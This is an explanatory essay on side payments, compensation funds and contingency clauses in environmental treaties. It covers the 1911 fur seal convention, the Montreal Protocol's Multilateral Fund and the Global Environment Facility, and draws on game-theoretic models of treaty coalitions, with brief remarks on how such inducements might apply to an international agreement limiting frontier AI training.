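# Compensation funds and side payments in environmental treaties as models for AI agreements

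## What a treaty side payment is

A side payment is money, technology or another benefit that a state receives so that joining an agreement leaves it no worse off than staying out. Environmental treaties have regularly used side payments since 1990, when the parties to the Montreal Protocol (the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer) created a Multilateral Fund to cover developing countries' costs of complying. Schemes for biodiversity, forests and the climate followed. Some researchers now suggest that an international agreement on advanced AI could use similar inducements.

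An intact ozone layer and a stable climate are global public goods. Every country benefits from them, including those that did nothing to provide them, and one country's benefit doesn't reduce another's. Each government therefore has a reason to let others do the expensive work, which economists call free-riding. A state can tax free-riders within its borders, but no comparable authority exists above states, so a treaty binds only the governments that choose to join.

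Every treaty thus faces a participation constraint, which means that a state joins only if it gains at least as much from the agreement, including any payments, as it would by staying out. Staying out can be attractive because, if the other countries go ahead anyway, the outsider benefits from their work without contributing.

Suppose one of four neighbouring countries can shut down a polluting process at a cost of 10, and the cleaner air would be worth 4 to each country. The four together would gain 16 for that cost of 10, but the polluter alone would lose 6, so it will not act unless the other three pay it at least 6. They would pay at most 12 between them, since that is all they gain. Any payment between 6 and 12 leaves no country worse off.

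The hard part of this bargain is deciding who pays. If all three neighbours split the minimum, each pays 2 and comes out 2 ahead. If one drops out, the other two still have reason to raise the 6, because each would pay 3 and come out 1 ahead. The dropout would keep its full 4, so each neighbour would like to be the one that drops out. But if two drop out, the third would have to pay 6 for a benefit of 4, so it refuses and everyone gets nothing. The likely result is two payers, one free-rider and a good deal of manoeuvring over who the free-rider will be.

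### When money enlarges a treaty

Economists worked out this logic for whole treaties in the early 1990s. In the standard model, each country decides whether to sign. The signatories then set their emissions as if they were a single country, while each outsider sets its own emissions in its own interest. Carraro and Siniscalco (1997), restating their earlier work in *International Environmental Agreements*, give two tests that such a coalition must pass. It is profitable if every member does at least as well as it would with no treaty. It is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. For identical countries, let P(s) be a member's payoff in a coalition of s countries and Q(s) an outsider's payoff when that coalition exists. Stability then requires P(s) > Q(s−1) and P(s+1) < Q(s).

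A treaty can easily be profitable for everyone and still be unstable, because Q rises as the coalition grows. The stable outcome in the model is a few signatories and many free-riders. Carraro and Siniscalco describe the situation as a game of chicken, in which each country would rather the others cooperated, but some will cooperate rather than let the treaty fail. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, review the literature and report two or three members in the founding papers, and never more than four under the quadratic cost and benefit functions that most authors use. That number comes from the model and is not a general rule of diplomacy. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, found that three countries are too many to sustain full cooperation on some problems, while 200 would count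 as a small number for others.

Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, showed that a treaty's few signatories can pay other countries to join, and can fund the payments from the treaty's own gains, but only with "some form of commitment". Suppose three countries have formed a stable coalition and could profitably pay a fourth to join. Once the fourth joins, the treaty delivers more, so each of the original three has more to gain by leaving and still enjoying the benefits while the other two pay. Unless the original members have committed in advance to stay, the enlarged treaty shrinks back. If they have, the payments can bring in every country.

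Finus (2004), in *Modesty pays*, objected that this result follows almost trivially from assuming that some countries will cooperate whatever happens, when the puzzle was why they would. A committed payer is also hard to reconcile with a theory of self-enforcing treaties, as Carraro and Siniscalco had acknowledged. Finus is right about the logic, but the result is still useful to negotiators because it directs attention to whether donors will keep paying. Finus notes that donors had built up a large backlog of payments under the Montreal Protocol and the Convention on Biological Diversity.

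Scott Barrett's "International cooperation for sale" (2001) showed how to avoid the commitment problem. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge (2008) summarise and extend his argument in *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?*. When countries differ strongly, everyone knows that some would never join a treaty without side payments, so their absence from such a treaty has the same effect as a commitment. Payments then add members that the treaty could not otherwise have had. In Barrett's model, this allows far more cooperation, even though no country is bound beforehand.

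The four-country example shows why. Suppose the neighbours still gain 12 between them, but one gains 10 and the other two gain 1 each. The big gainer will pay the whole 6 and come out 4 ahead. It cannot profit by holding out, because the two small gainers could raise only 2 and the deal would collapse. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge state the general condition that the gains from cooperation must be large enough to cancel the members' incentives to free-ride. With equal neighbours, a treaty of all four yields a joint gain of 6, but each of the three neighbours could get 4 by leaving. That adds up to 12, so no division of the 6 keeps everyone in. With one big gainer, the joint gain is still 6, but the members could get only 2 in all by leaving, so the 6 is enough to keep everyone in.

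How much cooperation payments can buy depends on how countries differ. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge solved a model with two types of country. When the types differ in how much they suffer from pollution, payments can buy more cooperation as the gap widens, and one or two badly affected countries make all the payments. When they differ only in the cost of cutting emissions, payments buy very little. A high-cost country can pay a low-cost one to join, but as membership grows, the low-cost members' incentive to leave grows faster than the funds available to keep them in. Payments can even shrink a treaty. In Hoel and Schneider's (1997) model they did so because the prospect of a transfer made countries less willing to join without one. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge trace that result to an unusual assumption about the social penalty for staying out.

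Recent models mostly relax the assumption that a country deciding whether to leave expects all the others to stay. In the model by Grabisch and colleagues, countries enter and leave one at a time and anticipate where the sequence will end. Leaving also carries a penalty, in money or reputation, so a member leaves only if its gain exceeds the penalty. Such a penalty can produce a larger stable coalition. Carraro and Siniscalco had to assume commitment, but this model treats it as a quantity that a treaty's drafters could try to raise.

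Their worked case also shows how to calculate the payment a reluctant member needs. Some of its countries suffer no damage from pollution, so they lose by joining. Each one's loss equals half the square of the emissions it gives up, so a cut twice as deep needs four times the payment. The exact formula depends on the quadratic benefit function, but the last units of restraint will usually cost more than the first. The number of members can also be a misleading guide to what a treaty achieves. Pavlova and de Zeeuw (2013), in the same review, found that large coalitions held together only when they included countries whose membership did little for the environment.

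### The fur seal treaty of 1911

The classic early case, which predates this theory, concerns northern fur seals. They breed on a few North Pacific islands, chiefly the American Pribilofs, the Russian Commander Islands and Robben Island, which was then Japanese. They spend much of the year at sea, where hunters of any nation could reach them. *The Northern Fur Seal* (Baker, Wilke and Baltzo, 1963) puts the catch on the high seas at almost a million skins between 1879 and 1909. Females made up 60 to 80 per cent of the catch, and hunters failed to recover many of the seals they shot or speared.

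The United States could not simply forbid this, because an arbitration tribunal in Paris had ruled in 1893 that it had no jurisdiction over foreign sealers on the high seas. Congress banned Americans from sealing at sea in 1897, which left the business to Canadians and, from 1901, the Japanese. *The North Pacific Sealing Convention*, a 1911 editorial in the *American Journal of International Law*, recounts the bargaining that followed. It gives the American side, and one of the American negotiators, Chandler Anderson, sat on the journal's editorial board.

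Britain, which conducted Canada's diplomacy, wanted cash for the income that Canadian sealers would lose. The United States refused to pay anyone for abandoning a trade that, in its view, no longer made money and would eventually exterminate the seals. It offered a share of the skins from the land harvest instead. Between 30 and 50 Japanese vessels were also hunting in the Bering Sea each year, so a deal with Britain alone would have been worthless, and Japan could expect the same compensation.

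The text of the *Convention between the United States and other Powers* (1911) settles the shares, which apply to both the number and the value of the skins:

| Herd | Canada | Japan | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pribilof Islands (American) | 15% | 15% | keeps 70% | none |
| Commander Islands (Russian) | 15% | 15% | none | keeps 70% |
| Robben Island (Japanese) | 10% | keeps 70% | 10% | 10% |

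Here too, the payers' commitment was in question. The United States kept the right to stop killing seals altogether, and a 15 per cent share of the skins would then be worth nothing. So it paid Britain and Japan $200,000 each in advance, to be recovered later by holding back some of their skins. The four powers' delegates called this "in effect merely a loan" in the official statement they released at the signing. The United States also guaranteed each country at least 1,000 skins a year, or $10,000 in any year when it banned commercial killing. Both guarantees lapsed if the American herd fell below 100,000.

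Besides arranging payments, the four powers closed their ports to sealing at sea, refused imports of skins that lacked an official mark, and let one another's navies seize offending ships. Barrett, in *International Environmental Cooperation in the 21st Century*, says the treaty succeeded because it banned sealing at sea, redistributed the take, enforced participation and compliance, and deterred newcomers. The import ban did much to deter newcomers, because a sealer from a country outside the treaty could still kill seals but could not land the skins in London, the market whose prices the treaty used.

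The treaty lasted thirty years, until Japan ended it in October 1941. Baker and colleagues report that the American herd grew from about 216,000 in 1912, a count that scientists later thought too low, to over 1.5 million by 1963. Between 1940 and 1962 it supported an average harvest of 62,300 male skins a year, slightly more than the sealers had taken at sea in their best year, 1894. Baker and colleagues credit sound management on land as well as international protection, so the payments were not responsible for the whole recovery. Canada, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States restored the 15 per cent shares in a new convention in 1957.

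The case fits the theory unusually well. Two countries owned nearly all the seals and had far more to gain than the others, and the total benefit grew as long as every country complied. Later treaties had many more parties and nothing as easy to divide as sealskins.

### What a payment may cover

Britain and the United States disagreed partly about what the money was for. A state that joins an agreement may face three kinds of loss. The first is the cost of complying, such as new equipment, inspectors or patrols, which can usually be documented with invoices. The second is forgone income, meaning what the state would have earned from an activity it agrees not to undertake. This can only be estimated, because it depends on a forecast of what would otherwise have happened, and Britain forecast a continuing trade while the United States forecast a dying one. The third is a loss of power, meaning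 military strength or leverage over rivals, which has no market price and which money may not be able to replace, though little of it was at stake in sealing.

A payment that covers only one kind of cost can be too small to bring a country into a treaty, even if it covers that cost in full. Suppose the cost of 10 in the four-country example is made up of 5 for new equipment and 5 in lost sales. A fund that reimburses all of the equipment pays 5, but the country needs 6 to join, so it stays out.

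An AI agreement might ask states not to train frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Or it might let them train such systems within limits on compute, meaning the chips and data centres needed, and require them to open those facilities to inspection. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes proposals for international bodies that would set standards, monitor compliance and detect unauthorised development. It also notes that the international agencies for nuclear energy and chemical weapons already help their members with peaceful uses, and suggests that an AI agreement could attract members by sharing safe applications. Inspection would create compliance costs that a fund could reimburse as usual. A state that gave up frontier training altogether would have little equipment to buy, and would mostly lose the income and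 power it could have gained from training.

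## 1987–1992: the ozone fund and the entry of China and India

Protecting the ozone layer required nearly every country in the world, whereas four countries could settle the sealing question among themselves. The main chemicals that damage the ozone layer, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), do the same harm wherever they are released. Manufacturers valued CFCs because they were cheap, non-toxic, non-flammable and stable, and used them to cool refrigerators, expand insulating foam, propel aerosol sprays and clean circuit boards.

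The stability of CFCs also makes them dangerous. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains the chemistry. CFCs neither break down nor rain out in the lower atmosphere, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine. The chlorine starts a chain of reactions that destroys ozone, the gas that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Less ozone means more skin cancers and cataracts, poorer crops and damage to marine life. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed this mechanism in 1974, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol (Plein, *A Story between Success and Challenge*, 2007).

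### The terms of 1987

Under the original Protocol, developed countries agreed to halve their production and consumption of five CFCs from 1986 levels by the late 1990s. They also agreed to freeze production and consumption of three halons, chemicals used in fire extinguishers. The treaty defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Because it limited both production and consumption, a country could not import what it no longer made, or keep its factories running for export.

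Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs and halons per person a year had ten extra years to comply. They are called Article 5 parties, after the article that grants the delay. The threshold left much room for growth. By the OECD's figures, which weight each chemical by its power to destroy ozone, China used 46,600 tonnes in 1986. With some 1.1 billion people, it could have reached about 330,000 tonnes before exceeding the threshold. The United States, the largest user, consumed 364,000 tonnes that year.

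The treaty imposed a trade ban in stages on countries that stayed out. Parties stopped importing the main CFCs and halons from non-parties in January 1990, and stopped exporting to them in January 1993. The next stage covered goods containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, car air conditioners and fire extinguishers. A list of these goods took effect in May 1992, and parties that did not object to it had a year to ban their import from non-parties. The treaty also provided for a possible ban on goods merely made with CFCs, from electronics to frozen food. The parties dropped the idea in 1993, after their expert panel advised that detecting the traces would cost far more than it was worth. Non-parties could escape the ban by showing that they were keeping to the treaty's limits anyway, so it penalized those that kept using CFCs freely.

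The 1987 Montreal Protocol created no fund. It called for technical co-operation and for subsidies where countries needed them. Many developing countries regarded these provisions as little more than a promise, according to *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010).

### Why China and India stayed out

China and India had more than a third of the world's people and used very little of its CFCs. Developed countries, with less than a quarter of the population, consumed 88 per cent. Both governments argued that the countries that had caused the damage should pay to repair it, and that their own budgets should go first to fighting poverty and disease. They had also been investing in CFC production, and by 1989 China had twelve factories and India had four.

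The treaty's members worried that economic growth would soon allow many millions of Chinese and Indian households to afford refrigerators. Pfluger cites projections that rising use in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil would double CFC production from its 1986 level, even if all four countries obeyed the treaty. That increase would have more than cancelled the cuts that rich countries had promised. Because the 1987 text itself permitted most of this growth, getting China and India to sign it would not have been enough. The members also needed them to switch to other chemicals earlier than the grace period required.

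China's ministries disagreed about whether to join. Zhao and Ortolano (2003), in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, reconstructed the argument from interviews with officials. The Ministry of Chemical Industry feared that imported substitutes would close factories that had only just opened. The State Planning Commission thought China had neither the money nor the skills to replace CFCs. The Ministry of Light Industry, which supervised the refrigerator makers, wanted to join because the trade ban would shut Chinese refrigerators out of the parties' markets. The ministries eventually agreed that China would not sign until the treaty guaranteed financial and technical aid.

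Joining the Montreal Protocol had fewer advocates in India. Two-thirds of the country's users of ozone-depleting chemicals were small or informal businesses, scattered across the country, and the government did not know how to find them all. Many of these firms expected switching to substitutes to bankrupt them. Officials worried about depending on foreign companies for the substitutes, and a vocal minority of the public saw the project as "green imperialism". India therefore pressed for outright transfer of the technology as well as money.

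### The bargain in London

At the parties' first meeting, in Helsinki in 1989, the Chinese delegation proposed an international fund. China wanted industrialised countries to finance it entirely and to supply the costlier substitutes free of charge. Most European governments had accepted the idea of new money by the spring of 1990. The United States had not, largely because it feared setting a precedent for more expensive problems such as climate change. It reversed its position in June, shortly before the parties met in London.

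Much of the remaining debate was about wording. The amended preamble, as printed in the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993), provides for additional money and describes the sum needed as "predictable" and the problem as scientifically established. A donor could later cite those words against using the fund as a model for a problem with open-ended costs. In another new passage, the parties acknowledged that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on the finance and technology they received.

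The parties set a budget of $160 million for 1991 to 1993 and added $80 million to cover the accession of China and India, making $240 million in all. The $80 million was in effect the price of two memberships, and it was low given that American companies alone were selling more than $500 million worth of CFCs a year in 1987. But it was only a first payment, since the amended treaty committed donors to meeting developing countries' agreed incremental cost (the extra cost of complying, by rules both sides accept), and later budgets were much larger. Joining also required little of either country at first, because the grace period meant they faced no freeze on CFCs until 1999.

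*Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theoretic analysis of the Protocol, concludes that developing countries had a relatively strong bargaining position but did not exploit it. It also identifies the ten-year grace period as a source of instability. One possible reason is that a country could spend those years building CFC factories and then ask for more money to close them.

The London text gave developing countries more voting power as well as money. Under the 1987 text, the parties could tighten limits on chemicals already in the treaty by a two-thirds vote, provided that the majority accounted for at least half of the parties' total consumption. No such change could pass without the rich countries, which consumed the most. The London text replaced the consumption condition with a requirement for majorities of both the Article 5 parties and the other parties. These decisions bind every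 party, including those that vote against them, so countries considering joining had good reason to want voting power. For India, which feared for its sovereignty, this may have mattered as much as a share of the $80 million.

China ratified in June 1991, with the approval of the National People's Congress, and India ratified in June 1992. Pfluger writes that both countries signed during the London meeting, but China became formally committed on the later date given by Zhao and Ortolano.

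### Who controls the money

The Multilateral Fund started work in 1991 on an interim basis. The amendment that provided for it did not enter into force until August 1992, so donors financed the fund for more than a year and a half before it took full legal effect. The parties made the fund permanent at the end of 1992.

An Executive Committee of fourteen governments runs the fund, seven from Article 5 parties and seven from the rest. The positions of chair and vice-chair alternate between the two groups. The committee tries to decide by consensus and votes if that fails. According to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024), a proposal put to a vote needs two-thirds of the votes overall and a majority in each group. With all fourteen voting, that means ten votes, including at least four from each group. The OECD describes a stricter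 rule of two-thirds within each group, or five votes from each. Under either rule, four donors or four recipients voting together can block a proposal. At the World Bank, by contrast, a country's voting power depends largely on how much capital it has put in.

The committee approves country programmes and projects, and four international agencies carry them out. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) concentrates on training, information and national plans. The United Nations Development Programme, the United Nations Industrial Development Organization and the World Bank handle most of the investment in factories. By 1997 the World Bank's projects totalled $250 million, about half of the fund's allocations.

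*The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre 2000) reports that the committee rejected all of these agencies' work programmes at its third meeting, in 1991, as confusing and overlapping. The agencies were shocked, and co-ordinated better afterwards. The committee also gave its secretariat growing authority to send weak proposals back before they reached a meeting. Recipients held half the seats on the committee, which could refuse them money only if at least some of them voted to refuse or if a proposal failed to win the required majority.

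### What brought countries in

Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined the Protocol before the London meeting. Membership then rose quickly, reaching 163 countries by 1997. The OECD infers that the grace period and the trade ban, both part of the treaty since 1987, were not enough on their own to attract developing countries. The timing fits that inference, but the trade ban only took effect in January 1990 and tightened over the next three years, as the fund was opening, so the ban may also have contributed to the rise.

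The participation constraint shows why dates alone can't settle the matter. Let F be what a developing country expects to receive from the fund, T the value of the trade it would lose by staying out, and C the cost of replacing CFCs. If it ignores its own small effect on the ozone layer, it joins when

F + T ≥ C.

F was zero until 1990 and positive afterwards. T grew with each stage of the ban and with each new member, because every accession shrank the market open to outsiders. C was falling. In 1989 DuPont, the major American producer, estimated that non-fluorocarbon alternatives would replace 32 per cent of CFC use by 2000, and four years later it raised the estimate to 49 per cent. Electronics firms found that new cleaning methods often cost less than the old ones. All three terms moved in favour of joining within a few years, so membership would have risen whichever of them mattered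 most.

Scott Barrett has stressed the trade ban, and South Korea is the best case for his view. It produced 36 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it consumed in 1989 and 52 per cent in 1990, and could probably have become self-sufficient. Early estimates put its cost of converting well above what it could expect from the fund. But South Korea had exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to the American and European markets. It joined in 1992 in response to that threat. The following year, the parties abandoned the ban on goods made with CFCs, which had proved impractical.

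*The Montreal Protocol Multilateral Fund* (DeSombre and Kauffman 1996) called the fund a partial success story. The case for the fund rests mainly on China and India, which said in advance that they would not join without money, stayed out until they got it, and then joined. Zhao and Ortolano conclude that the fund was China's main incentive. Their evidence comes largely from interviews with officials in 1997. Several of those officials worked for the agency that managed the fund's grants, so they had some reason to rate the fund's importance highly. The earlier quarrel between the ministries suggests that the trade ban also mattered. It had already persuaded the ministry with exports to protect, while the promise of aid answered the ministries that saw only costs.

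Money and trade pressure also affected different firms. Chinese refrigerator makers sold abroad, so they had to worry about the trade ban. Small foam makers sold at home and had no foreign customers asking them to change. Pfluger regards grants as the key inducement for such businesses. A trade ban alone might therefore have brought China into the treaty but left much of its industry with no reason to convert.

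Zhao and Ortolano, drawing on DeSombre and Kauffman, report that some experts believe rich countries slowed their payments once developing countries had ratified. If so, the donors themselves saw the money as a way to get developing countries to join.

The OECD considers it impossible to separate the influences, but suggests that the fund first brought in China and India, which gave the treaty critical mass, and the trade ban then made joining worthwhile for nearly everyone else. This sequence fits the cases well. It also implies that the $80 million did more than bring in two members, because their entry raised T for every country still outside.

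Statistical studies have tested parts of this account. *Why Cooperate?* (Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg, 2003) analysed countries' decisions on whether to ratify using a correlated probit, a model that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no choice while allowing for links between countries' choices. The study rejected free-riding as a motive for staying out and found little sign that countries followed their largest trading partners. It concluded that most countries acted without regard to what others did.

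The first finding fits China and India, which complained about cost and fairness. The second is evidence against the idea that each accession put pressure on the next country. The trade ban could still have had an effect, because a government might have feared losing access to the parties' markets as a whole without paying special attention to its biggest customers. A test of whether countries influenced one another also cannot measure the fund's effect, because the fund made its offer to all eligible countries at once. Comparing eligible countries with ineligible ones would not isolate that effect either, since it would mostly compare poor countries with rich ones.

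Wagner (2016), in *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation*, used ratification dates to estimate the sign and size of the effect that one country's entry has on other countries' incentive to join. In his model, each government decides in every period whether to join, and the net benefit of membership rises over time. Ratifications speed up if one country's entry makes joining more attractive to the others, as one would expect from a trade ban, and slow down if it makes staying out more attractive, as one would expect from free-riding. Wagner also ran simulations to explore what might cause the effect. The method can distinguish countries that respond to each other from countries that respond to the same trend. But ratification dates alone give little basis for separating the effect of cheaper substitutes from that of the fund's opening, because both raise the benefit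 of joining over time.

Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2022), in *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy*, found that trade liberalisation is associated with faster ratification of the amendments that added further chemicals. Trade pressure is a plausible reason, since a country that hasn't ratified an amendment counts as a non-party for trade in the chemicals it covers. But governments that open their markets may also be more willing to sign treaties of any kind, and the fund already existed throughout the period studied, so the result is little evidence of whether the fund was needed in 1990.

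China's own record suggests that the offer of money was not enough to bring it in when substitutes looked too expensive. China ratified the London Amendment within a year, but by 2003 it had not ratified any of the later ones. The main obstacle was methyl bromide, a pesticide that Chinese farmers used widely and that had no commercially viable replacement in China. The agriculture ministry and the state tobacco monopoly both objected to giving it up, even though China could not get further grants for methyl bromide projects without ratifying. The comparison with CFCs is imperfect, because the parties never banned trade in crops treated with methyl bromide, so the threat to China's exports was also weaker.

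Ratification also did not immediately limit either country's use of ozone-depleting chemicals. Between 1986 and 1994, China's annual use of CFCs and halons rose from 46,600 to 90,900 tonnes, and India's rose from 2,390 to 7,000. The grace period allowed both increases, and the fund still had to pay to convert the factories.

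## 1990–1994: duties that depend on finance, and the Global Environment Facility

China and India had secured a fund, but donors might still fail to pay into it. The London amendment addressed this risk in its contingency clause, which tied developing countries' compliance to finance and technology. Negotiators put similar clauses into the 1992 climate and biodiversity treaties and a 2001 chemicals treaty. Donors meanwhile set up the Global Environment Facility, a fund that serves several treaties and gives its largest contributors more control than they have over the Multilateral Fund.

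### The clause in four treaties

The wording was still under discussion just before the parties adopted the London amendment on 29 June 1990. UNEP's *Some Language for Consideration by the Parties Regarding Transfer of Technology* (1990), dated 28 June, proposed replacing all of Article 5. It also proposed that each party take "every practicable step" to get substitutes and related technology to developing countries.

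UNEP's *Article 5* gives the current wording of the clause. Under paragraph 5, developing countries' capacity to comply, and their actual compliance, "will depend upon the effective implementation of the financial co-operation" and technology transfer that the treaty promises. The clause applies only to the limits on producing and consuming the listed chemicals, so a country cannot use it to excuse a failure to report its data. It now also covers hydrofluorocarbons, the refrigerants that the parties added to the treaty in Kigali in 2016, so donors evidently still found it tolerable after a quarter of a century.

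The Climate Convention's version, Article 4(7), is broader because it covers all of a developing country's commitments. In 1992 these included reporting and planning but no fixed limit on emissions. The article ties "the extent to which developing country Parties will effectively implement" their commitments to how well developed countries meet their own commitments on finance and technology.

Paragraph 4 of the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Article 20. Financial Resources* is nearly the same as the climate clause, including the addition that development and the eradication of poverty are developing countries' "first and overriding priorities". A government could cite those priorities even if donors paid everything they had promised. The Stockholm Convention of 2001, which restricts long-lasting poisons such as PCBs, also requires donors to provide "new and additional" money. Its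 contingency clause, Article 13(4), also makes performance depend on technical assistance, and it balances the priority of development against the need to protect health and the environment.

Only the Montreal Protocol attaches a procedure to the clause, but the Climate Convention ties a deadline to funding. Article 12 required most developing countries to submit their first national report within three years of joining "or of the availability of financial resources". If the funding came late, the report could too, without a meeting having to decide who was at fault.

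### If the money does not arrive

An Article 5 party that cannot meet a limit under the Montreal Protocol must first write to the Ozone Secretariat, stating that it has taken all practicable steps and still cannot comply because finance or technology transfer was inadequate. The Secretariat forwards the notice to the other parties, who decide what to do at their next meeting, giving "due recognition" to the contingency clause. Until then, nobody may use the non-compliance procedure against the country.

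The protection ends with that meeting unless the parties extend it. An extension needs the same majorities as a decision about the fund, including a majority of the developed countries. Donors can therefore let the protection lapse even if every developing country wants to extend it.

Duval (1999), in *The Future of the Montreal Protocol*, interprets the procedure more generously, as exempting a developing country from penalties whenever poor funding caused its failure, though the text guarantees only a pause. Duval also argues that a notice would force donors to discuss the funding problem while the country remained in the treaty, and this is a good reason to consider it the best available option.

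Duval cites no formal use of the procedure, and none is well known. India came closest to a confrontation in 1994, when it threatened to leave the Protocol unless developed countries honoured their commitments. Donors had pledged $393 million for 1991 to 1994, but by October the fund had received only $216 million and disbursed $25 million. At the parties' meeting, the executive director warned of an "alarming trend" in unpaid contributions, according to UNEP's *Report of the 6th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*.

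India had little use for a formal notice at that point, because it was still in its grace period and had no failure to excuse. It also could not have carried out its threat quickly. According to Duval, a country could give notice of withdrawal only after four years in the treaty, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. India had ratified in 1992, so it could not have left before 1997. It would then have faced the ban on trade with countries outside the treaty.

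China also said it could not meet its commitments without more funding and technology. The government estimated that converting refrigerator production would cost $260 million. In 1996 China's environment agency reported a strategy for phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals gradually, while state planners were aiming for a 30 per cent increase in refrigerators that used CFCs. Unlike a public complaint, a formal notice would have invited other governments to ask whether China had taken all practicable steps. China would have struggled to argue that it had while it planned to make more CFC refrigerators.

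Developing countries made similar complaints at several meetings in the mid-1990s. Duval suggests that, by acting together, they could also block tighter limits or expose donors that had not paid. Either tactic would pressure donors without requiring proof that a particular funding shortfall had caused a particular country to fail to comply.

### An excuse or a statement of fact

Lawyers disagree about whether a contingency clause excuses a country that fails to comply for lack of money. On the narrow reading, "will depend" is a prediction, and the country remains bound even if donors default. The Montreal Protocol gives this reading some support, because the drafters would hardly have needed a separate procedure for giving notice and pausing enforcement if paragraph 5 already excused the country. But they also told the parties to take paragraph 5 into account when deciding what to do, so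 they must have meant it to have some effect.

Haidy Ahmed, who worked on Egypt's behalf in the International Court of Justice's climate case, takes the broader view in Völkerrechtsblog's *Who Pays?* (2026). She argues that Article 4(7) and the Paris Agreement of 2015, which recognises that developing countries need support to implement it, together make adequate finance a necessary condition for those countries' compliance. She also asks whether a donor whose payments are too small to be effective has complied at all.

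The court's advisory opinion of 2025 supports part of this argument. It found that developed countries are legally bound to provide enough climate finance for the Paris Agreement's goals to be achieved. Bansard notes that this level can be assessed from developed countries' capacity and developing countries' needs. But the court mentioned Article 4(7) only in brackets, as Ahmed complains, and did not say how a donor's default affects a recipient's own duties. A donor's default does not necessarily release the recipient from those duties, so the opinion supports the duty to pay much more strongly than it supports excusing recipients when donors fail to pay.

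The United States argued that contributions to the Montreal Protocol's fund were not a legal obligation. Duval points out that the fund "shall be financed by contributions" from developed countries, while other countries' contributions "shall be encouraged", which suggests that the drafters meant developed countries' contributions to be compulsory. In 1992, however, the parties failed to adopt a list of examples of non-compliance, largely because it included failure to pay.

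General treaty law offers little additional help. Duval considers unpaid contributions a material breach, which would entitle a developing country to suspend the Protocol towards that donor. But CFCs affect the ozone layer all countries share, so a country cannot suspend its limits towards one defaulting donor and keep them for everyone else.

Duval also thinks that a country could withdraw by pleading a fundamental change of circumstances, because finance was essential to its consent and complying without it would be far harder. This plea is hard to win. The International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's use of it in 1997, in a dispute with Slovakia over dams on the Danube.

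### Conditional pledges under the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement lets each country write its own climate pledge, and many developing countries have split theirs into an unconditional part and a part that depends on outside support. In 2022 Indonesia promised to keep its 2030 emissions 31.89 per cent below the projected level on its own, and 43.2 per cent below with international help. Ethiopia's 2021 pledge relied far more on support, offering a 14 per cent reduction unconditionally and nearly 55 percentage points more with help.

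In principle, this is clearer than a general contingency clause, because donors can see how much extra action a country is offering. But it also gives the country a reason to understate what it would do unaided, since anything it moves into the conditional part might attract money. The country also has a reason to overstate its projected emissions, because a high projection makes a given percentage cut easier to achieve.

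In *Conditional nationally determined contributions in the Paris Agreement*, Pauw, Castro and colleagues (2020) examined 168 pledges and found that most developing countries had attached conditions. Many of these conditions were poorly defined. A country might ask for finance or technology without saying how much it needed or which measures the support would pay for. The costs that countries did report exceeded all the climate finance that developed countries had promised.

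That makes donors unlikely to fund the conditional parts in full, but it doesn't show which parts have gone unfunded. Donors mostly report their spending by project and year, while pledges set national targets for emissions. A grant for a solar plant might help meet a conditional target, or it might pay for something the country had already promised to do by itself. The 2024 *Emissions Gap Report* estimated that delivering the conditional parts as well would lower global emissions in 2030 by about 3 billion tonnes more than delivering the unconditional parts alone.

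### A facility for several treaties

The Global Environment Facility began in 1991 as a three-year pilot run by the World Bank, UNDP and UNEP. It made grants for global environmental benefits that a country would not pay for by itself, and calculated incremental cost much as the ozone fund did. Donors favoured a single facility because they did not want a new fund for every treaty. Developing countries distrusted it because the World Bank, where rich countries had most of the votes, held the money and dominated the work. Countries also normally had to contribute several million dollars to take part in the pilot.

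The 1992 climate negotiations gave developing countries a chance to change this. They accepted the Facility as the Climate Convention's interim funding body, but Article 21 of the convention called for the Facility to be "appropriately restructured" and its membership "made universal". Article 11 required equitable and balanced representation and made the funding mechanism accountable to the convention's parties.

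Governments agreed on the new structure in March 1994. They abolished the entry fee and created a council of 32 members, with 16 from developing countries, 14 from developed countries and two from former communist states. The council tries to reach consensus. If it has to vote, a proposal needs support from members representing at least 60 per cent of the participating countries and at least 60 per cent of the money contributed.

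Developing countries can therefore block a proposal through their numbers, and a few large donors can block one through their contributions. The Facility's rule was a compromise between the World Bank's weighted voting and the United Nations' practice of one vote per country. It lets a donor gain influence by paying more, whereas on the Multilateral Fund's committee a small donor's vote counts as much as that of the United States.

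The Facility now serves the treaties on climate, biodiversity, desertification, persistent organic pollutants and mercury, and the newer agreement on marine life in the high seas. Each treaty's parties can give it guidance on priorities and eligibility, but donors negotiate its budget among themselves every four years, and the treaties have to share it.

### Dividing the money by formula

At first the Facility chose projects one by one, so a government had little idea of how much it could expect. In 2006 it began allocating money for biodiversity and climate by formula, and in 2010 it introduced a revised system. For each subject, the 2010 version gave a country a score of

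B^0.8 × P × G^(−0.04),

where B measures the global benefits available there, P measures the country's past performance and the quality of its policies and institutions, and G is an index of income per person. The country's share of the money was roughly its score divided by the total of all countries' scores, subject to minimum and maximum amounts.

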